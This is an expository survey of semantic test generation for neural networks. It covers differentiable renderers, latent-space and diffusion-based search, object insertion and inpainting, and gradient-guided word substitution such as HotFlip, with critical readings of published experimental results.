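Rotating a photograph turns everything in it by the same angle. A tester may instead want to turn only the car, move the sun or change the colour of a cow, and the pixels of a single photograph don't contain enough information for that. Researchers therefore put a picture-making program in front of the tested model. The program *R* takes a few meaningful numbers *q*, such as a car's angle and the direction of the light, and computes a picture x = R(q). If *R* has derivatives, the chain rule carries the model's gradient back to those numbers:

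dL/dq = Σ over pixels i of gᵢ · dxᵢ/dq

Here gᵢ is the input gradient at pixel *i*, and dxᵢ/dq is the rate at which that pixel changes with *q*.

The program can be a differentiable renderer, which computes a picture from a 3D description of a scene, along with the picture's derivatives with respect to that description. It can also be a generative model, a neural network trained on many pictures to turn a list of numbers into a new picture.

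### From the loss to the light and the pose

When a lamp lights a matt surface, a pixel's value is roughly the surface's reflectance times the lamp's strength times cos ω, where ω is the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp. With a reflectance of 0.5 and a strength of 200, a patch at 60 degrees has the value 50. If the lamp moves so that ω grows by one degree, the value falls by about 1.5. If the input gradient at this pixel is −0.02, darkening the pixel raises the loss, so the pixel adds 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03 per degree to the derivative of the loss with respect to the lamp's direction. The program adds up these contributions over the whole picture, and positive and negative ones partly cancel, as they do for rotation.

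An object's pose is harder, because turning a car also moves its outline. Suppose the car has a colour value of 200 and the road behind it 80. A simple renderer looks up the colour at the centre of each pixel. As the car's edge moves across a pixel, the value stays at 80 until the edge passes the centre, then jumps to 200. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so the gradient computed by the chain rule leaves out the outline's movement, even though the outline may be what makes the object look like a car. A renderer can fix this by averaging the colour over the pixel's whole area. If the car covers a share *f* of the pixel, the value is 80 + 120 · *f*, which changes smoothly as the edge moves. Redner, a differentiable renderer that follows rays of light through the scene, takes extra samples along edges to estimate the part of the derivative that comes from their movement.

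Objects that hide one another cause a different problem. If a car is completely hidden behind a truck, moving it by a centimetre changes no pixels except those showing its shadow or reflection. The derivative is correctly zero, but it doesn't indicate that moving the car a metre would bring it into view. The same problem occurs with a lamp behind a wall.

### Gradient steps and sampled camera angles

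*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) compared sampling with gradient search through the differentiable renderer Redner. The paper tested two image classifiers on 3,670 pictures, rendered from 3D models of 12 kinds of object, such as airplanes, buses and helmets, in front of a background. The gradient searches could change the camera angle and the object's vertices, the corner points of its 3D surface. Changing the lighting had no effect on accuracy.

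Each gradient search took five steps. One moved every parameter by a fixed amount according to the sign of its derivative, another took steps proportional to the gradient, and a third looked for a small change that would produce a wrong answer. The sampling methods tried five camera angles per object and kept the most confident wrong answer, if any. Random sampling drew the angles independently, while Halton sampling took them from a fixed sequence that spreads points evenly over the range. The wide range extended 0.75 radians (43 degrees) in either direction, and the narrow range 0.3 radians (17 degrees). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

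| Search | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Sign of the gradient | 52.9 | 46.8 |
| Proportional steps | 65.7 | 61.2 |
| Small-change search | 48.5 | 69.7 |
| Five random angles, wide range | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Five Halton angles, wide range | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| Five random angles, narrow range | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| Five Halton angles, narrow range | 75.7 | 79.3 |

On both models, five Halton angles from the wide range exposed more failures than any gradient search. Five random angles from that range exposed about as many as the gradient searches.

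The gradient searches had some advantages. They could change the vertices, while the samples differed only in camera angle. When the searches could change only the angle, VGG-16 scored between 54.3% and 74.1%, and only the small-change search did better than five random angles. On ResNet-50, the sign search took steps three times as large as on VGG-16. If the camera angles are in radians, it could turn the camera by up to 129 degrees, three times as far as the samples. Each gradient step also needs a backward pass through the classifier and the renderer. The gradient searches render each object five times, as sampling does, although Jain and colleagues call sampling inefficient because it takes five renderings to obtain one test.

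It is unclear why the Halton angles did so much better than the random ones, since both methods tried five points from the same range. A Halton sequence always begins with the same points, so perhaps these included an angle that is difficult for most objects.

As with the rotation of flat pictures, the gradient was not a good guide to failures even though a usable derivative was available. However, the searches took only five steps without restarts, and longer ones might do better. Models also misclassify some objects so easily that the choice of search hardly matters. VGG-16 recognised 96.9% of the buses in their original pose, but none after any of the gradient searches or after trying five random wide angles.

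Many of the pictures seem to be difficult in general, not just for the model whose gradient produced them. ResNet-50 scored 58.8% on pictures that the small-change search made with VGG-16's gradient, and 69.7% on pictures that the same search made with ResNet-50's own gradient, although with different settings. This fits the main result of *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2019), that familiar objects in strange poses easily fool neural networks.

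Retraining on the new pictures helped VGG-16. After training on pictures from the small-change search, it scored 87.9% when the search was repeated, up from 48.3% before retraining. Retraining helped ResNet-50 less reliably. After training on pictures from the sign search, it scored only 33.1% against a new search with proportional steps. Jain and colleagues did not retrain any model on the sampled pictures, so their results don't show that gradients produce better training examples.

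### Hiding objects from a detector

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, names the object's class and gives a confidence. It can miss an object or report one that isn't there, so researchers usually score it by mean average precision (mAP). They go through the boxes for one class from most to least confident. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of labelled objects found so far. A box commonly counts as right if its class is correct and its overlap with the labelled box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over the classes.

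Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and the detector reports three, but only its most and least confident detections are correct. Counting detections from most to least confident, precision is 1 when the first dog is found and 2/3 when the second is found. The average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83, or 83 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

Jain and colleagues used a second renderer to alter the cars in artificial street scenes and tested the SqueezeDet detector on them. Changing only one property, such as the colour, the weather or the car's position, left its mAP above 98, compared with 99.4 for the unaltered scenes. Changing position and orientation together lowered it to 82, and changing the car's shape as well lowered it to 65.9.

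A renderer needs a 3D description of each object, which a photograph doesn't supply. In *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (2020), Shetty, Fritz and Schiele avoided this requirement by training a network to redraw objects in photographs. The network represents an object's shape as a map of its parts, and its appearance as one code per part for colour and texture. The tester can therefore change a cow's coat while keeping its pose. A program removes the original cow from the photograph, fills the gap and pastes in the redrawn one.

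When a gradient search could change the appearance codes freely, it often produced unrealistic objects. Shetty and colleagues therefore allowed only mixtures of real appearances. They picked other objects of the same class as templates and mixed the templates' codes for each part:

new code = α₁ · code₁ + α₂ · code₂ + …

αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + …)

The search follows the gradient with respect to the numbers aⱼ. The weights αⱼ are positive and add up to 1 for any values of aⱼ, so the search cannot leave the allowed set and needs no projection. With a brown and a white cow as templates, a = (0, 0) gives an even mixture and a = (1, 0) gives 73% brown. Each part has its own weights, so the head can come mostly from one cow and the body from another.

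Shetty and colleagues tested YOLOv3, a popular detector, on about 37,000 everyday photographs from the COCO data set. Ten gradient steps on the appearance of one object per photograph lowered the detector's mean average precision (mAP) from 81.2 to 62.4. When the search could also move and resize the object, mAP fell to 59.5, and with two altered objects it fell to 46.5. Shetty and colleagues report a drop of more than 20 points from changing one object's appearance, but changing appearance alone lowered mAP by 18.8 points. The starting score was high because the detector had trained on these photographs. It scored 46.1 on the standard COCO test photographs.

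The drop may not be due to the gradient alone, because redrawing an object may itself make it harder to recognise. Pasting in random mixtures of the same templates would measure the effect of redrawing. Shetty and colleagues tried replacing an object with the template that raised the detector's loss the most, which needs no gradient. They report that this often fools the detector too, although the replacement may not fit the scene. Training on these pictures gave a mAP of 46.2 on COCO, slightly below the 46.5 from training on the optimised mixtures.

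The altered photographs gave some insight into why the detector failed. It labelled a dog that had been turned white a "sheep" because real sheep stood nearby. In other photographs, it missed a ball or a stop sign whose colours had been changed to match the background. People overlook camouflaged objects too, so whether that is a fault depends on what the detector is for. Human raters agreed with the original label for 93% of the altered objects, compared with 99% of real ones.

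The search worked less well on driving scenes with only ten classes, where it had to change an object drastically before the detector assigned it to another class. Shetty and colleagues obtained more realistic pictures when the search only lowered the detector's confidence that any object was present.

### Latent spaces and evolutionary search

The redrawing network still treats shape and appearance separately, whereas many generative models use a single code for the whole picture. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that turns a picture into a code and a decoder that turns a code back into a picture. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The latent space is the space of all codes. Searching it avoids the static-like patterns of pixel search, because most codes near those of real pictures decode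 to pictures that resemble the training data.

But the tester can no longer be sure of the label. A renderer that turns a bus by 40 degrees still draws a bus. If z₄ is the code of a handwritten 4 and z₉ the code of a 9, the codes

(1 − t) · z₄ + t · z₉

lead from one digit to the other as *t* goes from 0 to 1. Every picture on the way may look like handwriting, but somewhere the correct answer changes, and nothing in the code marks the place. Limiting the distance between codes doesn't solve this, because a short step may close the gap at the top of a 4 and turn it into a 9.

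Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, searched the codes of a VAE with a genetic algorithm. For handwritten digits, each code has 400 entries. The search tries to minimise this score:

score = ∞ if the model's answer is the same as on the seed

score = distance between the codes of the new picture and the seed otherwise

SINVAD creates its first candidates by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every entry of the seed's code, so they lie about √400 = 20 away from it. The score is infinite until the answer changes, so it doesn't guide the search to its first failure. SINVAD relies on the noise to find that failure, and then moves back towards the seed.

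The result is often an ambiguous picture, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Kang and colleagues use these pictures to identify which classes a model confuses. For each pair of digits, they counted how many of 1,000 searches turned one answer into the other. When they deliberately mixed up some 0 and 1 labels in the training data, this count rose sooner than the error rate on the ordinary test set.

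Decoders and neural classifiers are both differentiable, so one backward pass could supply the gradient for all 400 entries. But a search that doesn't use the model's internal computations would also work for a model that the tester can only query over the internet, and Kang and colleagues expect it to work for other kinds of model, such as those without derivatives. The score also jumps from infinity to a finite number where the model's answer changes, so a gradient search would have to maximize the loss instead. The highest loss may come from a code that the decoder turns into a poor image.

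### Using the gradient to choose features

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, measured what a tester loses without the gradient. Their tool, Detect, uses StyleGAN, a GAN that converts each random code into thousands of numbers called channels. Many channels control one visible property, such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting. Detect works as follows:

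1. Generate a picture and run the tested model on it.
2. Compute the derivative of the model's score for the target class with respect to every channel.
3. Keep the 15 most sensitive channels in each of the layers that control coarse and middle-sized features, and 5 in each layer for fine detail.
4. Change each of these channels separately by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the score, and record the ones that lower it by more than a threshold.
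5. Ask a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, whether the change affects the property that the tested model should recognise.
6. If it does, adjust the size of the change until the answer only just switches.

The gradient therefore only ranks the channels and gives a direction in which to change each one, much as it ranked Android features in DeepXplore. Step 4 measures the real effect of each change.

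On 50 random faces, channels chosen by a single gradient lowered the score by 0.51 on average. Averaging ten gradients at slightly different codes lowered it by 0.58, and finite differences by only 0.06. The differences between faces were larger than any of these averages, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.58 is weak evidence that averaging helps. Finite differences took 139.5 seconds because they require a separate run for each of the 9,088 channels. The single gradient took 5.5 seconds and the ten gradients 5.8, so each extra backward pass added about 0.04 seconds.

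The poor result for finite differences is surprising, because with a suitable step they estimate the same derivative. Chen and colleagues don't explain it, but the step may have been too small, or StyleGAN's random noise may have hidden the effect of individual channels. They also didn't test randomly chosen channels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better the gradient works than random selection.

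They then compared a simpler version of Detect, without the vision-language model, with Mimicry. Mimicry mixes the StyleGAN codes of examples from different classes and uses evolutionary search, which needs only the model's outputs, to find mixtures near the model's decision boundary. The table gives the average time per run and the distance from the decision boundary, where lower is better.

| Task | Detect: seconds; distance | Mimicry: seconds; distance |
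|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.3; 0.060 | 96.8; 2.996 |
| Gender | 3.8; 0.566 | 96.3; 1.867 |
| Dog breeds | 3.7; 0.457 | 12.3; 0.422 |
| Cars | 3.2; 0.644 | 51.0; 0.259 |

Detect was faster on every task and came closer to the boundary on faces. Mimicry came closer on cars, and the difference on dogs was not significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the car detector may respond only to broader changes than a single channel can make. The tools change different parts of StyleGAN's code and search differently, so Detect's speed can't be attributed to the gradient alone.

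The full version of Detect can reveal differences between classifiers that test accuracy does not show. Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers that recognise glasses with 99.7% and 99.2% accuracy. They counted a channel as influential if it lowered a classifier's score by 40%. Of the influential channels, 65% had to do with glasses for the first classifier, compared with 41% for the second. The others changed things like the eyebrows, the clothing or the lighting. A 40% drop often leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, so influential channels are evidence of what a model depends on, but not necessarily of mistakes.

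### Moving codes along chosen lines

A tester can also decide on a direction in the latent space without consulting the gradient. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, move codes towards the average code w̄, because GANs tend to draw more realistic pictures there:

w′ = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 the code stays the same, and with ψ = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average. Two searches use only the classifier's outputs. The mixing search, adapted from Mimicry, blends the seed's code with that of a rival class and looks for the smallest share of the rival that changes the classifier's prediction, halving the interval at each step. It may miss an earlier failure if the prediction changes back and forth as the rival's share grows. The other search lowers ψ from 1 to 0.5 in stages and stops as soon as the prediction changes.

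Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 failures for each setting, and two people judged whether each picture was a valid example of its class. The table gives the number of valid failures and the number of seeds the search needed. In the adaptive setting, ψ falls only until the classifier accepts the seed.

| Search | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, ψ = 1 | 11; 504 | 23; 431 | 13; 275 |
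| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20; 455 | 24; 392 | 17; 158 |
| Mixing, adaptive ψ | 15; 161 | 22; 169 | 13; 255 |
| Lowering ψ only | 19; 499 | 25; 93 | 16; 266 |

Moving codes towards the average clearly helped on digits. The differences on the other data sets are small enough to be due to chance, since each setting had only 25 pictures. Adaptive mixing found the most valid failures per seed on digits, and lowering ψ alone found the most on clothing. On CIFAR-10, mixing with ψ = 0.5 found the most, with 16 valid failures from 118 seeds.

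Pictures nearer the average are more realistic, but they also resemble each other more. On digits, the measured variety of the valid pictures fell from 0.194 at ψ = 1 to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. A tester looking for rare conditions may therefore not want to move every picture towards the average.

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, move the seed's code towards the code of a randomly chosen example from another class. Their tool, LATTE, divides the line between the two into ten equal parts and takes a single step of *E* parts:

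z′ = z(seed) + (E/10) · (z(other) − z(seed))

Duan and colleagues limit *E* to 5, because larger steps bring the picture closer to the other example than to the seed. LATTE then replaces the new code with the nearest entries in a fixed list, so that the decoder receives codes it has learned to turn into pictures. This replacement makes the picture change in jumps, with a derivative of zero between them, as it does when rotated by copying the nearest pixel.

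LATTE needs only the model's predictions, and it doesn't use them to choose its next step. It still found more failures than SINVAD and Mimicry, which use the model's predictions to guide their search. The table gives the number of failures and the time in seconds for three of the six models in the single-model tests. All the tools started from the same 100 seeds and had the same budget.

| Model | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
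|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, digits | 322; 11.8 | 2,451; 38.3 | 2,982; 8.7 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 684; 13.5 | 4,287; 41.8 | 5,513; 9.6 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 815; 72.3 | 5,429; 198.4 | 6,284; 51.3 |

LATTE saves time because its steps are independent, so a GPU can decode and test many images at once. Each tool used its own generator, so the comparison is between whole tools, not just their search rules. The tools also have different aims. SINVAD looks for the smallest change that alters a prediction, while LATTE may go halfway to another class and counts every altered prediction as a failure.

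If a test image lies halfway between a 4 and a 9, the model may be correct to change its answer. Duan and colleagues therefore treat these cases as signs of unstable decisions, not as definite errors. They also used a separate vision network to measure how far the tests had moved from their seeds. On digits, the average distance was 0.112 for LATTE, 0.135 for SINVAD and 0.159 for Mimicry. These averages do not show that the seed's label still applies to the images on which the model failed.

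In an experiment with pairs of models, two clothing classifiers, each more than 92% accurate, disagreed on 4,726 of LATTE's 10,000 pictures. SINVAD produced 676 disagreements, and CIT4DNN, which covers combinations of latent values systematically, produced 2,696. When two accurate classifiers disagree on almost half the pictures, many of those pictures probably lie between two classes and may have no single correct label.

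### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it in each of many steps. A tester can steer it with the tested model's gradient. At each step, the program estimates the finished picture x̂, runs the tested model on it and adds a small push that raises the loss:

next picture = denoised picture + s · ∇L(θ, x̂, y)

The gradient here is with respect to the current noisy picture, and *s* sets the strength of the push. If *s* is too large, the picture stops looking real.

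If the generator removes the noise in 50 steps, one steered picture takes 50 forward runs of the generator and 50 backward passes. Each backward pass goes through both the tested model and the generator, because x̂ depends on the generator's output. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward run, steering roughly triples the computing time per picture. A fair test would therefore compare each steered picture with the one, out of about three unsteered pictures, on which the tested model does worst.

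Chen and colleagues chose StyleGAN over diffusion models partly for this reason and partly because the codes of diffusion models don't separate individual properties well. If a steered picture differs from an ordinary one in its lighting, background and object shape, the tester can't easily tell which change caused the failure.

### Failures that come from the generator

A search for the highest loss may end at appearance codes that the generator draws poorly, because a badly drawn cow can fool a model just as an unusual one can. Shetty and colleagues found signs of this when they trained YOLOv3 on images from the free search of appearance codes. Its mAP on COCO fell from 46.2 to 45.8, while training on mixtures of real appearances raised it to 46.5.

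Renderers also make errors. The one Jain and colleagues used for street scenes left visible flaws even when it changed nothing, so they re-rendered all the unaltered scenes and retrained SqueezeDet on them before the experiment. Retraining prevents the detector from failing just because the images look rendered, but the results then apply to the retrained detector, not to one trained only on the original images.

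A tester who doesn't want to retrain the model can redraw each seed from its unchanged parameters or latent code and run the model on the result. Suppose a model scores 95% on the seeds, 85% on the redrawn seeds and 60% after the search. Redrawing alone accounts for 10 of the 35 points lost. Changes in the scene account for at most the other 25, because the search may also have moved to codes that the generator draws less well than the seeds.

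## Experiments with object and word substitution

A search can turn a rendered car by one degree or move a latent code a short way, and the result is still a picture worth testing. Replacing a dog with a bicycle allows no such small step, because a blend of the two pictures only shows a dog with a faint bicycle across it. Word substitution has the same problem. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding, and a search can move that list a little way from "dog" towards "cat". But no word has the numbers in between, so the derivative exists but describes a change that the tester can't make to the sentence.

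If there are few enough substitutions, the tester can instead try them all. With 50 objects and 100 positions, each seed gives 5,000 pictures, and 1,000 seeds give 5 million. Inserting two objects raises the number to about 12.5 million per seed. A 20-word sentence with ten possible substitutes for each word has only 200 single replacements, but about 7 × 10²⁰ versions if any number of words may change. Most tools therefore sample from the choices or restrict them with rules of thumb.

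### Inserting an object into a photograph

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, presented MetaOD, which pastes an extra object into a photograph and checks whether a detector still finds everything else. It prepares each picture as follows:

1. Cut objects out of other photographs with a segmentation network, which marks the pixels that belong to each object.
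2. Discard the smallest 90% of the cut-outs in each category, since many are blurred or incomplete.
3. For each category in the target photograph, choose the cut-out whose pixels most resemble the objects already there.
4. Scale it to the average size of those objects, without rotating it.
5. Paste it close to an existing object, without overlapping any.

In the main experiment, 1,000 photographs supplied 5,843 cut-outs in 79 categories. Step 3 leaves one cut-out per category, so the search is mostly over positions.

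The metamorphic relation is

detections on the original = detections on the new picture, without the inserted object

The boxes may shift slightly, as long as the old and new ones overlap enough. MetaOD ignores the inserted object because a visible seam could make it hard to recognise, in which case missing it would not clearly be a detector error.

Wang and Su chose positions near existing objects after a trial in which they pasted a bird into 50 photographs. Nearby positions caused 2,529 errors across eight detectors, compared with 1,454 for random positions, and every detector made more errors with the nearby positions. Placing objects near existing ones is a fixed rule, so it requires no extra model runs. When an insertion causes an error, MetaOD also moves the object to the centre of the other objects. If the error disappears, it tries a position halfway back, and continues in this way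 to find other positions that cause errors.

The full test covered four commercial detectors, from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four public ones. Of 292,206 pictures, 38,345 (13.1%) caused a failure, and the rates for individual detectors ranged from 10.5% to 15.6%. About a quarter of the failures came from moving an object that had already caused one. Wang and Su checked about 800 pictures by hand and found only missed objects and reports of objects that weren't there, with no wrong category names.

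The relation uses the detector's output on the original image as the standard, so some of these failures may not be mistakes. If the detector reports a nonexistent dog in the original and drops it after the insertion, MetaOD counts the correction as a failure. It also counts a failure if a bicycle's confidence falls from 51% to 49% when the threshold is 50%. Pasting a patch of plain background in the same place would help measure how many of the changes depend on the added object.

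The test took 613 hours, or about 7.5 seconds per picture. At that rate, trying 50 objects at 100 positions would take more than ten hours for each seed.

Wang and Su also retrained a detector on driving scenes. Further training on the original 900 photographs gave a mean average precision of 9.3. Adding 900 pictures that had caused failures gave 10.5, while adding 900 that MetaOD had not selected for failures gave 8.6. The evaluation used only 100 photographs, so these differences are weak evidence. The new pictures also kept the labels of their backgrounds, so the pasted object was unlabelled, which may teach the detector to ignore it.

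A tester can also remove an object. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) inserts and deletes objects to test driving systems that combine the views of several vehicles. The system must detect the inserted object and stop reporting the deleted one, while its other detections stay the same. According to the paper, requiring exactly equal detections would cause many false alarms, because the bounding boxes shift slightly. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removes an essential part of an object and asks a vision-language model whether the part is there, so the correct answer changes from yes to no. It has only 118 pictures, because people chose the photographs and checked each edit.

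### Masking part of a picture and refilling it

Pasting leaves the original object in place. To replace it, a program has to cover it with a mask and draw something else there. *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2023) presents early work on GENFUZZER, a tool that does this with a diffusion model. GENFUZZER picks a random seed image, such as a photograph of a dog in sunglasses on the back seat of a car. A segmentation network masks the dog, and another program changes "dog" to "panda" in the caption. The diffusion model then fills the mask to match the new caption, and "panda" becomes the new label. GENFUZZER repeats this for each remaining class in the data set, so ten classes give nine new pictures per seed.

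GENFUZZER then applies two filters. One rejects pictures that score too low on an automatic measure of realism or of agreement with the caption. The other keeps a picture only if it raises a coverage measure, such as neuron coverage. Coverage isn't used to choose the replacement, since GENFUZZER tries every class.

Missaoui and colleagues report gains of up to 26% in coverage criteria. These are percentage points, as one measure rose from 42.86% to 68.75% on photographs of leaves. Another value rose by more than the reported maximum, from 11.67% to 42.55%. Across three classifiers and five measures, 14 of the 15 values rose, and the other fell from 1.61% to 0.73% on CIFAR-10.

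It is unclear what these gains mean. Missaoui and colleagues say that they added the new pictures to the original test set, which can't lower neuron coverage. But for their only baseline, pictures altered by random noise, 11 of the 15 coverage values were below those of the original set. The figures may therefore describe the new pictures alone. Missaoui and colleagues also don't report how many wrong answers the classifiers gave. The experiment is better evidence that a program can replace objects automatically than that coverage helps to choose replacements.

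In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used refilled pictures to count how often detectors miss objects. The detectors they tested look for whatever a text prompt describes. They combined up to four random dictionary words into a description of a strange object and had a diffusion model draw it on the road in place of a real one. After discarding failed drawings by hand, they had 3,539 pictures from 179 scenes. With the prompt "object", the detector Grounding DINO missed 16% of the generated objects and 14% of the real ones. With "something on the street", it missed 54% of the generated objects, so the wording of the prompt mattered far more than whether the object was real.

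The choice of object mattered less than where it was placed. Mütze and colleagues filled each scene many times with different objects. The detectors missed none of the objects in most scenes, but almost all of them in some. A tester with 5,000 combinations should probably try a few objects at many positions before trying many objects at a few positions. However, each scene had only one mask in these counts, so the apparent effect of location may be due to distance, size or lighting.

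Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting*, let an expert choose what to change. Their tool, SemProbe, tests a camera system that detects hands near a saw blade. The expert masks a region of a picture and picks a condition from a list based on where the system will operate. Heavy sawdust lowered the detector's recall by 0.39, cut-resistant gloves by 0.27, low light by 0.20 and motion blur by only 0.01. They present these as representative values and don't say how many pictures they used. They don't search for the worst condition, but a safety engineer may learn more from a known problem with gloves than from an unusual picture found by a search.

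Gradients can still guide image generation once someone has chosen what to draw. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) keeps the object, masks everything around it, and adjusts the diffusion model's starting noise to raise the detector's loss. The object's pixels stay the same, so its label should still apply. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) instead trains a small network for each test case, which steers the diffusion model towards a picture on which the tested model fails. Both methods search among continuous settings of the generator, so they avoid the discrete choice of which object to draw, such as a dog or a bicycle.

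A refilled picture is useful only if the generator drew what the tester requested. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* that image editors can add the wrong number of objects, draw the wrong category or put objects in implausible places. Their tool first plans a labelled box for each new object and then draws inside the boxes. On aerial photographs of traffic, its mean count error was 0.817, compared with 2.744 for the best of the other tools. They built it to make training data, but a miscounted object does more harm in testing, because a correct detector would seem to have missed an object.

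### Estimating the effect of every word from one gradient

Text has no mask to refill, but its choices are easier to list, since every possible replacement is in the vocabulary. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to estimate the effects of all of them at once. A one-hot input describes each position in a text by a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The entry for the word at that position is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing word *a* with word *b* changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. To first order, the loss therefore rises by

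estimated gain = ∂L/∂x[b] − ∂L/∂x[a]

where x[b] is the entry for word *b* at that position. One forward and one backward pass give all these derivatives. For a sentence of 20 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, that is an estimate for each of about 200,000 replacements, which would otherwise take 200,000 model runs. *OutFlip* (2021) uses the same formula to generate sentences outside a classifier's intended domain.

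The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from one word to the next. A small made-up sentiment classifier shows how this can go wrong. Each word has two numbers, *u* and *v*, and the classifier computes

s = 3 · max(0, u) + v

The classifier outputs "positive" if *s* is above zero. For a positive review, its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). The table compares two replacements for "good" in "a good film".

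| Word | (u, v) | Gradient entry | Estimated gain | Actual loss | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0.2, 1.0) | −0.269 | | 0.184 | |
| decent | (−0.4, 0.9) | 0.050 | 0.319 | 0.341 | 0.157 |
| fine | (0.1, 0.1) | −0.067 | 0.202 | 0.513 | 0.329 |

The gradient ranks "decent" first, but when the model is run on both sentences, "fine" raises the loss about twice as much. Going from "good" to "decent" lowers *u* by 0.6, and the estimate counts the whole drop, although max(0, u) stops falling once *u* reaches zero. Real models contain many such points where the slope changes abruptly, and two words are usually far enough apart that going from one to the other crosses some of them.

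Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly changed single characters. They searched for combinations of changes with beam search, which keeps the ten most promising texts at each stage, computes new gradients for each and extends them by one more change. Five changes take roughly 50 forward and 50 backward passes. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, testing every possible change at every stage would take about 700,000 forward passes.

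They tested this on a classifier that sorts news articles into four subjects. By changing at most 10% of the characters, the search made the classifier give wrong answers with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. A search that tried random character changes did much worse, so the gradient helped choose among discrete options here. Training on character changes chosen by gradient lowered the search's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, while training on random changes lowered it only to 95.63%.

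The estimated effects of several changes also have to add up to roughly their combined effect. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) provide some evidence in *VLTest*, using models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the picture alone, the question alone, and both together. In one test, the model said that some donuts were brown after either change but yellow after both. Adding the two separate effects predicted the wrong answer in 83.5% of such joint failures for which they had the model's scores. The other 16.5% depended on the combination. They measured these effects with full model runs, though, so gradient estimates would add their own error. The 83.5% figure also leaves out cases where the sum predicted a failure that didn't happen.

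### Keeping the correct answer the same

A misspelled word usually remains readable, but replacing a word can change the correct answer. In the review "this was a good movie", replacing "good" with "bad" is one of the best ways to raise the loss, but the model should then change its answer. The gradient can't be used to distinguish this from a failure, because it measures only how the loss changes for the old label. Requiring the new word to have a similar embedding isn't enough to prevent this, since "good" and "bad" appear in many of the same sentences and can have similar embeddings.

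When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words, they required a word and its replacement to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech. They also didn't allow the search to replace common function words or merely change a word's form. Under these rules, HotFlip produced only 41 altered film reviews that the classifier mislabeled, 2% of those the classifier had originally labeled correctly. Some of the replacements were odd. For example, changing "good" to "terrific" in a very negative review made the classifier label it positive.

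The low number doesn't establish that the classifier was reliable, because the rules may also have excluded many suitable replacements. A filter for meaning is stricter than a sentiment test requires, since only the sentiment has to stay the same. For example, changing "film" to "book" in "a good film" changes the meaning but leaves the review positive.

Duan and colleagues filter new texts with a language model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. "Two women play tennis" implies "two people play tennis", but not the reverse, so replacing "women" with "people" loses information. The filter keeps a new text only if the model gives at least 80% probability that the new sentence follows from the original, and at least 80% that the original follows from the new one. Without the filter, 78.8% of 3,000 new texts kept the expected answer, according to an automatic judge. The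 filter accepted 70.8% of the texts, and 93.1% of those it accepted kept the answer. It also rejected about one in six of the texts that kept the answer.

A picture change and a text change can each preserve the correct answer but alter it when combined, so checking them separately is not always enough. Duan and colleagues found this in 8.3% of the suspected joint failures they examined.

Translation needs a different kind of filter, because the tester may want the meaning to change in a known way. A system should translate "The dog sleeps on the sofa" into German as "Der Hund schläft auf dem Sofa". If the tester replaces "dog" with "cat", the result should be "Die Katze schläft auf dem Sofa", with only the noun and its article changed. The replacement must fit the sentence grammatically and make sense in it, but it needn't be a synonym. The comparison must also allow for other correct translations,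 such as a different word for "sofa".

A gradient search on the translation needs its own loss. Translation systems usually assign a probability to each output word, and the loss is the sum of −ln(probability) over a correct translation. If the tester keeps the old translation as the standard, the probability of "Hund" might correctly fall from 0.9 to 0.001 when a cat replaces the dog, which alone raises the loss by 6.8. The search would then favour correctly translated replacements. Leaving the article and noun out of the sum avoids this, but the tester must know which output words the replacement should affect.

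### Relaxing, sampling and ranking the choices

Even with a suitable loss and filter, the search still has to pick a word or an object. One way to use gradients for this is to relax the choice into a weighted mixture. The search replaces a single embedding by

e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

The search then follows the gradient with respect to numbers aⱼ. It divides each aⱼ by a constant τ and computes the weights pⱼ from the results, using the formula that Shetty and colleagues used to mix cow coats. A mixture of coats was still a plausible coat, but the search must eventually replace a mixture of words with a single word, usually the one with the largest weight, and the failure may then disappear.

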